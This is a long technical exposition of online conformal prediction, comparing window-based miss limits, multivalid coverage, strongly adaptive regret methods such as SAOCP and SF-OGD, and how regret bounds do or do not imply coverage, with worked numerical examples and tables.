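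A lower limit on misses needs some slack below the upper limit. If every rolling window of 1,000 rounds had to contain exactly 10 misses, a miss would have to enter the window exactly when another left. The pattern of misses in the first 1,000 rounds would then repeat forever, and on arbitrary data the method could guarantee this only by outputting full and empty sets.

Few users want an empty set. If the concern is that the sets are too wide to be useful, it is better to limit the number of full sets in a window or track the average width. However, limiting width can raise the miss rate on arbitrary data. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies methods whose intervals are on average at most a given factor longer than the best fixed interval with the target coverage. On some sequences, any such method must miss more often than the target allows, by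 a multiple that depends on that factor. But when the data arrive in random order, a method can come close to the target coverage with intervals no longer than the best fixed one.

### Realised misses or the conditional miss rate

Anyone with the record can check a limit on realised misses by counting them. Wang and Girolimetto's R package reports rolling-window coverage separately for each forecast horizon, and a specification should also state whether one-hour and six-hour forecasts share an allowance of misses.

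The number of misses in a block depends partly on luck. Even if every set has a conditional miss rate of exactly 1%, about 42% of 1,000-round blocks will contain more than 10 misses, so an ideal method would often fail a limit of 10 misses. With a limit of 20, fewer than 0.2% of blocks would fail by chance.

A limit on the average conditional miss rate avoids this problem, although a limit on the rate in every single round is impossible on arbitrary data without full sets. Nobody can observe the conditional miss rate directly, but Fang bounds its sum over time by the number of misses plus a margin for chance. This bound holds at all times with a chosen probability. Bounding the sum over a window requires subtracting one running total from another, and both totals have margins that grow at least as fast as the square root of the elapsed time. For a window of fixed length, these margins eventually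 exceed the whole allowance.

Fang's simulations show how often the method must output full sets to keep its guarantee. The target miss rate was 5%, and the distribution changed twice in 10,000 rounds. With a fixed window of 500 rounds, the method output full sets 96% of the time. With a window that always covered the latter half of the record so far, it output full sets in 46% of the first 4,000 rounds but only 7% of the last 3,000. Ordinary adaptive conformal inference output full sets at most 2% of the time. In its worst 500-round window, its average conditional miss rate was 7.5% in the median run, which is respectable for a method with no such guarantee.

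A limit on realised misses is the practical choice for a fixed window and arbitrary data. Liang and colleagues argue that users who can accept some assumptions about how the data drift should aim to control the conditional miss rate instead, because that is closer to conformal prediction's original guarantee.

### Calendar blocks as groups

A user may also care about rounds that are not consecutive, such as all Mondays. With a target miss rate of 10% and one forecast per day, a method that misses on 70% of Mondays and never on other days still meets the target over a long record.

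Multivalid prediction aims for the target coverage in every group that the user specifies, and groups may overlap. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) developed it into a practical algorithm in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) allow group membership to depend on the past record, provided it is known before the prediction. "March", "Mondays" and "the week after a storm" qualify, but "the 500 worst rounds of the year" does not.

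The algorithm divides the range of possible thresholds into buckets and keeps a separate coverage account for each pair of group and bucket. In each round, it combines the accounts of the groups to which the round belongs. It then looks for two neighbouring buckets, one with too many misses and one with too few, and chooses at random between two thresholds at their border. Coverage must therefore be right for each group even among rounds with similar thresholds, which rules out mixing full and empty sets. (Ramalingam and colleagues connect this property to a stronger form of regret, called swap regret.)

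For n rounds in a group and bucket, the coverage gap shrinks roughly like 1/√n, in expectation over the algorithm's random choices. The theorem assumes that the scores do not concentrate on single values, which a user can ensure by adding a little noise. The bound also has a multiplier that grows at least like the square root of the number of groups times the number of buckets. With twelve monthly groups, ten buckets and hourly forecasts, the bound exceeds 100%. Bastani and colleagues believe that a better proof could reduce the multiplier. Treating every rolling window as a group would make the bound useless, since there are almost as many windows as rounds.

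For calendar months alone, the any-window bound is much stronger. With a step size of 0.05, it allows at most 21 excess misses, or a coverage gap of at most 2.9 percentage points in a 730-hour month. Multivalid prediction is more useful for groups scattered through time. Bastani and colleagues tested it on stock returns with 20 groups, which were every trading day, every second day, and so on up to every twentieth. They disturbed the returns differently in each group. Their algorithm kept the correct coverage in the groups, but adaptive conformal inference did not.

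Ramalingam and colleagues offer a simpler alternative. It gives each group its own adjustable term and, in each round, adds up the terms of the groups that apply. Excess misses in any group grow no faster than the square root of the total number of rounds, so the bound is useful only for calendar blocks much longer than that square root. In their experiments, the method reached the target coverage faster than the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, but it does not control coverage separately for each threshold.

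The following table applies a 1% target to several specifications.

| Specification | Longest run of misses allowed | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 misses in each block of 1,000 rounds | 20 | An 11th miss in the same block |
| At most 10 misses in any 1,000 consecutive rounds | 10 | 11 misses within 1,000 rounds |
| At most 5 misses in any 100 rounds and 10 in any 1,000 | 5 | 6 misses within 100 rounds, or 11 within 1,000 |
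| At most 1 miss in any 100 rounds | 1 | Two misses less than 100 rounds apart |
| Discounted total of at most 10 misses, factor 0.999 | 10 | 20 misses within 1,000 rounds, or a long-run rate above 1% |
| Between 8 and 12 misses in any 1,000 rounds | 12 | 13 misses within 1,000 rounds, or 993 covered rounds in a row |
| Average conditional miss rate of at most 1% over any 1,000 rounds | No fixed limit | More than 10 sets that are certain to miss within 1,000 rounds |
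| At most 1% misses on each weekday, over a year of hourly forecasts | 24 | A 13th miss on the same weekday |

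## How to minimise regret on every window at once

Limiting misses controls how often a method fails within a window, but not how sensible its thresholds are. Limiting regret does control how sensible they are, but ordinary regret compares the method with one threshold for the whole record. If the data change partway through, that threshold can perform so poorly that a method matches it and still fails for a long stretch.

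### How low regret can hide a bad half

Suppose alpha is 0.1 and every score is 0.2 for 5,000 rounds, then 0.8 for the next 5,000. The best single threshold for all 10,000 rounds is 0.8. It has no loss in the second half, but it is 0.6 too high in the first, so its total pinball loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × 5,000 = 300.

A method that starts at 0.2 and then sets each threshold to the 90% quantile of all past scores has no loss in the first half. After the change, its threshold stays at 0.2 until more than a tenth of the past scores are 0.8, which takes 556 rounds. The method misses in all of them, with a loss of 0.54 each time and 300.24 in total. Its regret over the whole record is therefore only 0.24.

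This is banking again, with losses in place of misses. The loss of 300 that the method saved in the first half offsets its failures in the second. On the second half alone, where a threshold of 0.8 has no loss, the method's regret is 300.24.

*Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2007) describes the same problem in route planning. One path through a network is shortest for the first half of the rounds, and another path of the same length is shortest for the second half. Existing efficient algorithms start with the first path, then drift towards an almost even split between the two. This keeps overall regret low, but regret within the second half grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

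### Regret on windows of every length

Hazan and Seshadhri proposed measuring regret on each window against the best single decision for that window. They defined adaptive regret as the largest of these values across all windows in the record, whatever their length.

Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, pointed out that adaptive regret gives little information about short windows. For many problems, the lowest adaptive regret that any method can guarantee grows like √T, which is about 1,000 for a record of a million rounds. If the loss in a round is at most 1, regret on a window of 500 rounds can't exceed 500 anyway.

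They therefore defined strongly adaptive regret separately for each window length k. If q_t is the method's threshold in round t and ℓ_t is the pinball loss in that round, then

strongly adaptive regret at length k = max over r of [ Σ ℓ_t(q_t) − min over q of Σ ℓ_t(q) ],

where both sums run over the k rounds from r to r + k − 1. The best threshold q may differ from window to window. In the example above, the strongly adaptive regret at length 556 is 300.24, or 0.54 per round.

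Daniely and colleagues call a method strongly adaptive if, for every length k, this quantity is at most some power of log T times the lowest regret that any method can guarantee over k rounds. For thresholds and scores between 0 and D, the target is therefore a regret of about D√k, up to logarithmic factors.

### Experts that start at different times

To do well on a window starting in round r, a method would ideally ignore everything before r. Hazan and Seshadhri therefore start a new copy of an ordinary learning algorithm in every round. Each copy is called an expert. The expert from round r uses only data from round r onwards, so its regret on a window that starts there is the ordinary regret of a new run.

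Nobody knows in advance which starting round will matter, so a second algorithm combines the experts and gives more weight to those with lower losses. On any window, the regret then has two parts:

(method's loss − expert's loss) + (expert's loss − best threshold's loss).

The weighting algorithm has to keep the first part small, and the expert the second.

The simplest version keeps every expert forever, so it has 10,000 experts by round 10,000. Hazan and Seshadhri reduced this to a number of order log T by giving each expert a limited lifetime. Their rule, which they credit to David Woodruff, ensures that for any earlier round s, some expert that started in the first half of the stretch from s to the present is still running. That expert covers at least the second half of the stretch. Repeating the argument on the remainder divides a window of length k into at most about log₂ k + 1 pieces,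 each covered by one expert. But their proof bounds the regret on each piece by the regret of a full-length run, so the total grows by a factor of log k and still depends on T instead of the window length.

### How lifetimes set by powers of two cover any window

In the simplest form of the rule that the conformal version uses, an expert lives for as many rounds as the largest power of two that divides its starting round. Experts that start in odd rounds last one round, while the one from round 12 lasts four. Over the first eight rounds, this gives:

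| Round | Rounds covered by the new expert | Experts alive, by starting round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 4–7 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| 6 | 6–7 | 4, 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 8 | 8–15 | 8 |

The number of live experts in round t equals the number of 1s in t written in binary, so it never exceeds 13 in a record of 10,000 rounds.

In round 8, every older expert has expired, and the same happens at each later power of two. A lifetime multiplier, g, can keep some older experts active in these rounds. With g = 2, experts 4, 6 and 7 are still active in round 8 alongside the new one.

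Any window now splits into a few consecutive lifetimes. For example, seven experts cover the 1,000 rounds from 5,001 to 6,000. Expert 5,001 covers one round, expert 5,002 covers the next two, and expert 5,004 covers the next four. Experts 5,008, 5,024 and 5,056 then cover 16, 32 and 64 rounds. Expert 5,120 has a lifetime of 1,024 rounds and covers the remaining 881 rounds of the window.

The lifetimes grow this quickly because each expert lasts for the largest power of 2 that divides its starting round. If an expert starts at an odd multiple of 2^u, it lasts 2^u rounds, so the next one starts at an even multiple of 2^u, which is divisible by at least 2^(u + 1). Each lifetime in the chain is therefore at least twice as long as the one before, and only the last can be cut short.

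Suppose the regret on each piece is at most a constant times the square root of its length. The square roots of the seven lengths are 1, 1.4, 2, 4, 5.7, 8 and 29.7, which add up to 51.8. The square root of the whole window's length is 31.6, so splitting the window makes the bound only 1.6 times larger. Using 31.6 for each of the seven pieces would have given 221.

In general, square roots of lengths that keep halving form a geometric series, whose sum is at most 3.41 times its largest term. The total for a window of k rounds is therefore at most 3.41√k, however many pieces there are. (A shortened last piece doesn't break this limit, because the pieces before it then fill less of the window.)

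Daniely and colleagues introduced this way of adding up the pieces, with a slightly different set of lifetimes. For every power of two, they divide time into blocks of that length and run one expert per block, so several experts can start in the same round. A window then splits into pieces whose lengths grow and then shrink. For example, rounds 1 to 30 split into pieces of length 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

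Jun, Orabona and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting*, showed that starting one new expert per round works just as well if each expert's regret bound holds after every round, not only at the end of a planned run. This is necessary because a window can end while an expert is still running. In their experiments, this schedule with g = 2 had lower losses than the blocks with roughly the same amount of computation.

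### Weighting the experts by coin betting

In the method of Daniely and colleagues, each expert's weight changes by a factor of

1 + rate × (method's loss − expert's loss)

per round, where the rate is 1/√lifetime, capped at 1/2. The method follows one expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Jun and colleagues replaced these weights with a betting scheme that has no rate to set. Every expert starts with a notional wealth of 1. Its gain in a round is the method's loss minus its own loss, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Before each round, it stakes a fraction of its wealth equal to

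sum of past gains / (number of past rounds + 1),

and its wealth then changes by the stake times the new gain. An expert with a positive stake gets a weight proportional to it, while the others get no weight, and their negative gains count as zero. The method's decision is the weighted average of the experts' decisions.

An expert that keeps beating the method gains wealth quickly and soon dominates the average. Because the loss is convex, the loss of the averaged decision is at most the average of the experts' losses. The experts' total wealth, weighted by their initial shares, therefore never rises above 1. A large lead over the method would require more wealth than this limit allows, which bounds the method's regret against each expert.

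The table below, based on a comparison by Jun and colleagues, shows how the regret due to the weighting fell. The window has k rounds and ends in round s, and the table omits constants.

| Method | Regret added by the weighting | Running time compared with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hazan and Seshadhri, all experts kept | √(T log T) | T |
| Hazan and Seshadhri, limited lifetimes | √(T log T) × log k | log T |
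| Daniely and colleagues | √k × log s | log T |
| Jun and colleagues | √(k log s) | log T |

The constants also matter. For losses between 0 and 1 and a window ending in round 10,000, Daniely and colleagues' theorem adds about 530√k for the weighting, and Jun and colleagues' theorem adds about 67√k. With one new expert per round and the 3.41√k limit, the weighting term falls to about 28√k.

Jun and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with 1,000 fixed options and 600 rounds, where the best option changed after rounds 200 and 400. On average over 50 runs, their method recovered from the changes faster than its competitors and had the lowest loss once it had settled.

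### Several step sizes side by side

Gibbs and Candès applied the idea of combining experts to conformal prediction in their 2022 paper on arbitrary distribution shifts. Their dynamically tuned method, which Bhatnagar and colleagues call FACI (fully adaptive conformal inference), runs several copies of adaptive conformal inference with different step sizes and gives more weight to copies with lower recent pinball loss. The user doesn't have to choose one step size, but every copy runs from the first round to the last, so none starts afresh after a change.

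The method still has a learning rate of its own, which determines how quickly the weights shift between copies. According to Bhatnagar and colleagues, its regret on a window of k rounds is of order

D²/rate + rate × k,

up to logarithms. A rate of D/√k makes this about 2D√k, which is as good as one could hope for at that length. But one rate can't suit all lengths. If the user tunes it to windows of 10,000 rounds, with D at 1, the first term alone is 100. The bound is then useless for windows of 100 rounds or fewer. For windows of a million rounds it is about 10,100, five times what a rate chosen for that length would give.

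### SAOCP and its expert

Bhatnagar and colleagues' own method, strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), starts a new expert every round and covers all window lengths at once. The user supplies alpha, the highest possible score D and the lifetime multiplier g. Each round has four steps:

1. The method removes expired experts and starts a new one at the threshold it used in the previous round. The new expert's weight is zero.
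2. It averages the thresholds of the live experts, using the coin-betting weights, and outputs the set for that average. If no expert has a positive weight, it uses default weights that favour the oldest experts.
3. The true answer arrives. Its score determines the pinball loss of the averaged threshold and of every expert's threshold.
4. Every live expert updates its threshold, and the method updates the experts' wealth and weights.

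The published listing of SAOCP divides the sum of past gains by the number of past rounds, whereas Jun and colleagues divide by that number plus one. SAOCP's proof relies on their result, so their divisor is the safer choice for implementers.

The experts are copies of SF-OGD (scale-free online gradient descent), which is adaptive conformal inference with a self-adjusting step:

next threshold = threshold + (D/√3) × (miss − alpha) / √(sum of squared slopes so far).

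The slope in each round is alpha − miss, so the fraction is exactly 1 or −1 in an expert's first round. The threshold then moves by 0.58 × D, even if the set covered the answer. With D = 1 and alpha = 0.1, another miss raises the threshold by about 0.17 after 100 rounds with 10 misses, but by only 0.017 after 10,000 rounds with 1,000 misses.

After any number of rounds t, the regret of SF-OGD is at most

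(1 + √3) × D × √(sum of squared slopes),

which is about 0.82 × D√t if a tenth of the sets miss. The bound holds at every t, as the one-expert-per-round schedule requires.

SF-OGD also works on its own, but like other methods with shrinking steps, it responds slowly to changes that come late. If the threshold is at 0 and all scores jump to 1 after 10,000 rounds with a 10% miss rate, the update rule implies that misses continue for about 59 rounds, or about 183 if the jump comes after 100,000 rounds. SAOCP regularly adds new experts with large steps, so it can respond faster once those experts have gained weight.

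To bound SAOCP's regret on a window, the proof splits the window into expert lifetimes. On a piece of length m, the weighting adds at most D√(m × (7 log T + 5)), where log is the natural logarithm, and the expert adds at most (1 + √3) × D√m. Summing over the pieces multiplies the constants by 3.41, and rounding up gives

strongly adaptive regret at length k ≤ 15D√(k × (log T + 1)),

for all k at once. (One line of the published proof has √(1 + √3) where the result it cites gives 1 + √3. With the larger constant, the final bound still holds for every T from 3 upwards.)

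No method can guarantee regret of lower order than D√k on a general problem of this kind, so the dependence on k is optimal apart from the logarithm. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove separate theorems about coverage.

### What the bound is worth at 10,000 rounds

With D = 1, alpha = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the factor √(log T + 1) is 3.195 and the bound is 47.9√k. As long as the threshold stays between 0 and 1, the loss in any round is at most 0.9, so regret on k rounds can't exceed 0.9k under any method. The bound is lower than 0.9k, and therefore informative, only on windows of more than about 2,800 rounds. With the unrounded constants from the proof, the minimum is still about 1,760 rounds.

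Even on longer windows, the bound permits the behaviour it is meant to exclude. A policy could output full sets for 9,000 rounds and empty sets for the last 1,000. Its loss would be at most 900 in the final 1,000 rounds, where the bound allows 1,516, and at most 1,800 over the whole record, where the bound allows 4,793. The policy would satisfy the bound on every window, despite missing 1,000 times in a row. SAOCP wouldn't necessarily behave this way, but its regret theorem can't rule it out in a record of this length.

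Plain adaptive conformal inference has a much smaller bound. Hazan and Seshadhri noted in passing that ordinary gradient descent already has good adaptive regret in some settings, and the pinball loss turns out to be one of them. The usual proof tracks the squared distance between the threshold and the best fixed threshold. It can begin in any round, because the threshold always stays within its range. For every window, it gives

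regret ≤ (D + step size)² / (2 × step size) + (step size / 2) × (sum of squared slopes in the window).

With a step size of 0.05, a window of k rounds has at most 0.1k + 21 misses, so the sum of squared slopes is at most 0.09k + 16.8. The regret is then at most about 11.4 + 0.00225k.

| Window length | Largest possible regret | SAOCP's bound | Bound for adaptive conformal inference, step size 0.05 |
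|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 479 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,516 | 13.7 |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,625 | 18.2 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,389 | 22.7 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,793 | 33.9 |

On every window for which SAOCP's bound is informative, adaptive conformal inference has a smaller regret bound at any step size from 0.001 to 1. In theory, SAOCP does better on long enough windows, because its regret per round tends to zero as the window grows, while that of adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size need not. But against a step size of 0.05, SAOCP's bound becomes the smaller one only on windows of nearly a billion rounds.

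These are worst-case limits, and SAOCP's is probably far from tight because it sums pessimistic estimates over every piece of a window. For a record of ordinary length, any choice of SAOCP over a constant step should therefore be based on its measured performance, not this theorem.

### Guarantees that follow from low regret on every window

A bound on strongly adaptive regret also limits regret against a benchmark whose threshold may change several times. If the threshold changes m times, the record splits into m + 1 windows, each with a fixed threshold. The method has low regret on each window and does not need the times of the changes as input. Jun and colleagues show that a bound of c√(k log T) on every window gives a total regret of at most c√((m + 1) × T log T). With SAOCP's constants, however, three changes in 10,000 rounds already give a bound of about 9,590, which is more than the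 largest possible loss of 9,000.

In the extreme case, the benchmark uses the perfect threshold in every round and has no loss. Bhatnagar and colleagues bound SAOCP's regret against it by order D × (V^(1/3) × k^(2/3) + √k), up to logarithms, where V is the total distance the scores move from round to round within the window. The bound is useful if the scores drift smoothly. If they jump by a similar amount every round, as noisy scores do, V and the bound both grow in proportion to k.

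For fading windows, Yang and colleagues proved in 2026 that a strongly adaptive method has low discounted regret at every discount factor simultaneously. The discounted bound is the method's usual regret bound with k replaced by the total weight of the rounds. Earlier work had achieved the same rate for a limited range of factors, using an algorithm designed for discounted regret. For SAOCP with a factor of 0.999 and T at 10,000, the new bound is 1,516, although the discounted regret can't exceed 900.

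The same paper collects much stronger bounds, which grow only logarithmically, for losses with enough curvature. These bounds don't apply to the pinball loss, because it consists of two straight lines.

Another way to get low regret on every window is to combine regret bounds directly, without a separate algorithm to weight the experts. *Parameter-Free, Dynamic, and Strongly-Adaptive Online Learning* (2020) does this and obtains regret of order √k, up to logarithms, on every window of length k. Its method is for general online learning rather than conformal prediction.

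### When the method sees only the loss of its own choice

SAOCP can compare its experts because the true answer reveals the loss of every possible threshold. Many decision problems give less feedback. For instance, a lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan. Daniely and colleagues proved that no algorithm can be strongly adaptive if it receives only the loss of the action it chose.

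The proof uses two actions, the first with a constant loss of 0.5 and the second with a constant loss of 1. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds. Each use of the second action adds 0.5 to the regret, so the algorithm can use it at most 200 times on average. Now divide the rounds into 400 blocks of 25. In at least one block, the expected number of uses is at most 0.5, so the algorithm has a probability of at least one half of never trying the second action in that block.

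If the data are changed so that the second action has a loss of 0 in that block, an algorithm that doesn't try it there can't detect the change, and loses 12.5 more than the best action over the 25 rounds. The expected regret on the block is at least half of that, or a quarter of the block's length. The same argument works for longer records. An algorithm with low overall regret can only rarely try the action that looks worse, so it must miss an improvement in that action if the improvement falls in a certain long window.

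Daniely and colleagues note that an algorithm with this limited feedback can still achieve a weaker guarantee, namely low total regret against a benchmark that changes a limited number of times.

If the system reports only whether each set missed, SAOCP can't calculate its experts' losses. Adaptive conformal inference still works because its update uses only that information, and its regret bound for every window still holds. This bound doesn't contradict the theorem, because a miss also shows that a higher threshold would have had a lower loss, whereas in the theorem's proof the loss of one action reveals nothing about the other.

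## How to tell whether low regret on a window means good coverage there

Low regret on a window implies good coverage there only under extra assumptions about the scores, or if the regret is of a stronger kind. A threshold that is 0.0001 too low and one that is 0.5 too low both produce a miss, but the pinball loss of the second is 5,000 times larger. A method can therefore have almost no regret on a window and still miss in every round. It can also have exactly the right number of misses but high regret.

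### Almost no regret, and a miss in every round

A small change to the earlier example of a threshold just below a constant score makes the regret negligible on every window. Suppose every score is 0.5 and the threshold is always 0.5 − 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, so every prediction set misses. At alpha = 0.1, the loss is 0.9/T per round. A threshold of 0.5 would have no loss, so the regret on a window of k rounds is 0.9 × k/T, which never exceeds 0.9. With T at 10,000, the regret over 1,000 consecutive misses is 0.09, while the upper bound from SAOCP's regret theorem on such a window is 1,516.

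The example does not depend on knowing T. A threshold of 0.5 − 1/√t in round t also misses in every round, and its regret on any k rounds is at most 1.8√k. That is the best order of regret any method can guarantee, at every window length at once. This threshold even converges to the perfect value of 0.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in their work on gradient equilibrium that convergence to the best threshold does not ensure coverage, because the slope of the pinball loss jumps at that threshold.

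The failure can also occur when scores vary, as they usually do. In an example by Ramalingam and colleagues, the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the threshold is always slightly below the score. Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and the thresholds are 0.49 and 0.99. The method's loss is 0.009 per round, while the best single threshold, 1, has an average loss of 0.025 because it is too high in every other round. The method never covers the answer, yet its regret is negative on every window of two or more rounds, because following the scores saves more loss than the misses add.

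A smoother loss would not solve the problem. For squared error, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for any sequence of answers, there is a sequence of predictions that has exactly zero regret but whose average differs from the average answer by at least one standard deviation of the answers.

### Exact coverage with large regret

Conversely, the policy of giving full sets and then empty ones meets the coverage target, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Bhatnagar and colleagues calculate that if every score is half the maximum, the regret is at least alpha × (1 − alpha) × the highest possible score × T. With alpha at 0.1 and scores up to 1, the regret is at least 900 over 10,000 rounds.

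Spreading the misses evenly, one in every ten rounds, also makes coverage right on every window, since any k consecutive rounds contain k/10 misses, to within one. The regret is still 0.09 per round on every window whose length is a multiple of ten. Someone who wants both accurate coverage and sensible thresholds therefore has to require each separately.

### SF-OGD and SAOCP on arbitrary data

SF-OGD, the algorithm that SAOCP uses for its experts, has a coverage theorem of its own. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that on any data with bounded scores, the gap between its long-run miss rate and alpha is at most of order

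log T / (alpha² × T^(1/4)).

The proof uses the fact that the threshold stays within a fixed range, so its net movement over any stretch is limited. With a constant step size, this would directly limit the excess misses. Since SF-OGD's steps shrink, the proof divides the record into about T^(1/4) blocks, treats the step as constant within each, and bounds the resulting error. The constants are so large that, with alpha at 0.1 and T at 10,000, the bound is about 185, although the gap can't exceed 0.9. The bound falls below 0.9 only after about four quadrillion rounds.

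A more direct calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a much better result. SF-OGD's steps never increase, so the summing argument for shrinking steps applies, and it can start in any round. For every window,

size of the excess misses ≤ 3.73 × √(sum of squared slopes up to the end of the window).

The factor 3.73 is the width of the threshold's range, D + 2 × D/√3, divided by D/√3. With alpha at 0.1, the right-hand side is at most about 118 after 10,000 rounds. (The sum of squares depends on the number of misses, but the bound limits that number.) The miss rate is then within 1.2 percentage points of its target over the whole record, and within 11.8 points over any 1,000 rounds. The gap over the whole record shrinks like 1/√T instead of T^(−1/4). For windows of a fixed length, the bound loosens as the record grows.

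No comparable theorem exists for SAOCP as people run it. The obstacle is that SAOCP averages its experts' thresholds. Suppose two experts with equal weight have thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, and the score is 0.6. Only the first expert misses, so the experts average half a miss, but the averaged threshold of 0.5 gives a full miss. Each expert corrects for its own misses, so the sum of the experts' updates does not track the misses of the combined method.

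Bhatnagar and colleagues avoid this obstacle by analysing a randomised variant. It picks one expert in each round, with probabilities equal to the weights, and uses that expert's threshold. The expected miss is then the weighted average of the experts' misses. For any β between 1/2 and 1, they bound the gap between the average expected miss rate and alpha by a quantity of order

T^(1/2 − β) + T^(β − 1) × S.

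To define S, they divide the record into about T^(1 − β) blocks and add up how much the experts' weights and step sizes change within each block. If S grows no faster than T^γ for some γ below 1 − β, the gap tends to zero like T^(−m), where m is the smaller of β − 1/2 and 1 − β − γ. (The paper prints both of these exponents with the opposite sign, which would make the bound grow.)

The theorem is conditional because nobody has shown that SAOCP's weights change slowly enough. Each block can add as much as 2 to S, and if most blocks do, the second term stays roughly constant as the record grows. Every block has more than √T rounds (100 in a record of 10,000), so the condition requires most of the weight to stay on the same long-lived experts through most blocks. But SAOCP is designed to move its weight to new experts after a change. The theorem is therefore most useful for records with few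 changes, where SAOCP has the least advantage over simpler methods.

The main forecasting experiments tested SAOCP on four datasets with three forecasting models. Its average coverage ranged from 86.4% to 89.5%, close to the 90% target but below it in all twelve cases. Some competing methods also fell short on the same data, so averaging thresholds may not be the cause.

### Coverage on a window when the scores are random

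Bhatnagar and colleagues prove a coverage result for SAOCP on every window, but it requires assumptions about the distribution of the next score, given everything observed so far and the current round's features. The right threshold for a round is the 90% quantile of that distribution.

One assumption is an upper limit on the density of the scores, so they can't concentrate on a single value. A slightly wrong threshold then has only a slightly wrong miss rate. This excludes the examples with constant scores and the dry season in which hourly rainfall always has a score of 0. Another assumption is a lower limit on the density near the right threshold, so a wrong threshold has a noticeably higher expected loss. This limit depends on a parameter q. If q is 2, the density stays above a positive constant, while a larger q allows it to fall to zero at the right threshold.

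The right threshold may move, but the bound gets worse if it moves a lot within the window. Let V be the sum, over the rounds of the window, of the expected squared distance between the right threshold and its average, measured as a fraction of the highest possible score. Up to constants and a logarithm, the average gap between coverage and target on a window of k rounds is then at most

k^(−1/(2q)) + (V/k)^(1/q).

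The proof is easiest to follow for independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the right threshold is always 0.9 and q is 2:

1. If the method's regret on the window is at most R, its expected total loss exceeds that of a constant threshold of 0.9 by at most R.
2. A threshold that is off by d has an expected loss that is higher by d²/2. The average squared error of the thresholds is therefore at most 2R/k.
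3. A threshold that is off by d has a miss rate that is off by d, so the average gap in the miss rate is at most √(2R/k).

SAOCP's regret is of order √k, so √(2R/k) is of order k^(−1/4). When the right threshold moves, even the best fixed threshold has some extra loss, which produces the term with V.

The rate is slow. At 10,000 rounds, k^(−1/4) is 0.1, and halving it takes a window 16 times as long. If q is 3, the corresponding term is 0.22. The logarithm raises the 0.1 to 0.17, and the constants raise it much further. With T and k both at 10,000, SAOCP's regret bound is 4,793, so the three steps above give a gap of 98 percentage points, which is uninformative even in this very easy case. By the same calculation, the gap falls to 5 points only at about 3.3 billion rounds.

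Only the first step involves SAOCP, so the argument works for any method with a regret bound on the window. For adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05, the regret bound is 33.9 over 10,000 rounds and 13.7 over 1,000. From these bounds, the same steps give average gaps of at most 8.2 and 16.6 points. Under this theorem's assumptions, the simpler method therefore has a better guarantee than SAOCP over windows of these lengths.

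The theorem's proof bounds the average distance between the conditional miss rate and alpha. This distance is never negative, so too much coverage in one round can't offset too little in another. However, the bound holds only in expectation, for a window chosen in advance. It does not limit the worst window that an auditor could find by searching a finished record.

Low regret on every window is particularly useful after a sudden change. Suppose the right threshold jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 halfway through a window. Then V/k is 0.09 and its square root is 0.3, so the bound for the whole window is weak. But the theorem also applies to each half separately, where V is zero. Averaging the two halves' bounds gives a bound only 19% larger than it would be without the jump.

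Differences between rounds can keep low regret from ensuring coverage even if nothing changes over time. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low ordinary regret is enough for coverage if the scores are independent draws from one smooth distribution and the threshold does not depend on the features of the round. They also show that it is not enough if the threshold may depend on the features. In their example, two kinds of round occur at random, with scores of 0.5 and 1, and a method that uses thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 respectively never covers.

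SAOCP's threshold doesn't depend on the features, but the right threshold in the theorem does. If two kinds of round are equally common and their right thresholds are near 0.5 and 1, V/k is about 0.06 and its square root about 0.25, however stable the data are. A user who relies on the theorem should therefore choose a score that adjusts for the difficulty of the round, such as the forecast error divided by its expected size.

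By contrast, the any-window bound for constant steps holds without a density or a stable quantile. With a step size of 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, it limits the gap over 10,000 rounds to 0.21 percentage points on arbitrary data. It limits only the net number of misses, not the gap in each round. Gibbs and Candès argue that assumptions about the data would improve bounds of this kind very little without a good starting value. In an idealised model with no noise, a nominal level that starts d away from the correct one produces d/(step size) excess misses in the long run. For their step size of 0.005 and a distance of 0.4, that is 80 excess misses.

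### Linearized regret

A stricter form of regret does give coverage on arbitrary data, for any algorithm. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* derives coverage from linearized regret. For a comparison threshold u, this is

sum of slope × (method's threshold − u),

where the slope is alpha − miss, as before. It replaces the pinball loss in each round with a straight line that touches the loss at the method's threshold. A convex loss never lies below such a line, so linearized regret is at least as large as ordinary regret. In the example with thresholds of 0.4999 and scores of 0.5, every slope is −0.9. Against u = 1, each round adds 0.45, for a total of about 4,500 over 10,000 rounds. The ordinary regret was below 1.

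The proof relies on a simple inequality. In every round,

−slope × threshold ≤ (1 − alpha) × score.

After a miss, this holds because the threshold was below the score. In a covered round, the left-hand side is zero or negative. Adding up the rounds and rearranging gives

excess misses × u ≤ (bound on the linearized regret against u) + (1 − alpha) × (sum of the scores).

Dividing by a large u makes the last term small. With scores up to 1 and alpha at 0.1, that term can be as large as 0.9 × T before the division, so limiting the excess misses to 5% of the rounds requires a u of at least 18. The regret bound must therefore hold against thresholds far above any score, and against negative thresholds to limit overcoverage. SAOCP's theorem bounds ordinary regret, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

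The paper's own algorithm, UP-OCP, treats each round as a bet on whether the set will miss. It needs neither a step size nor a limit on the scores. It starts with a wealth of 1, and in round t it computes

share = (misses so far + 1/2) / t,

threshold = wealth × (share − alpha) / (alpha × (1 − alpha)).

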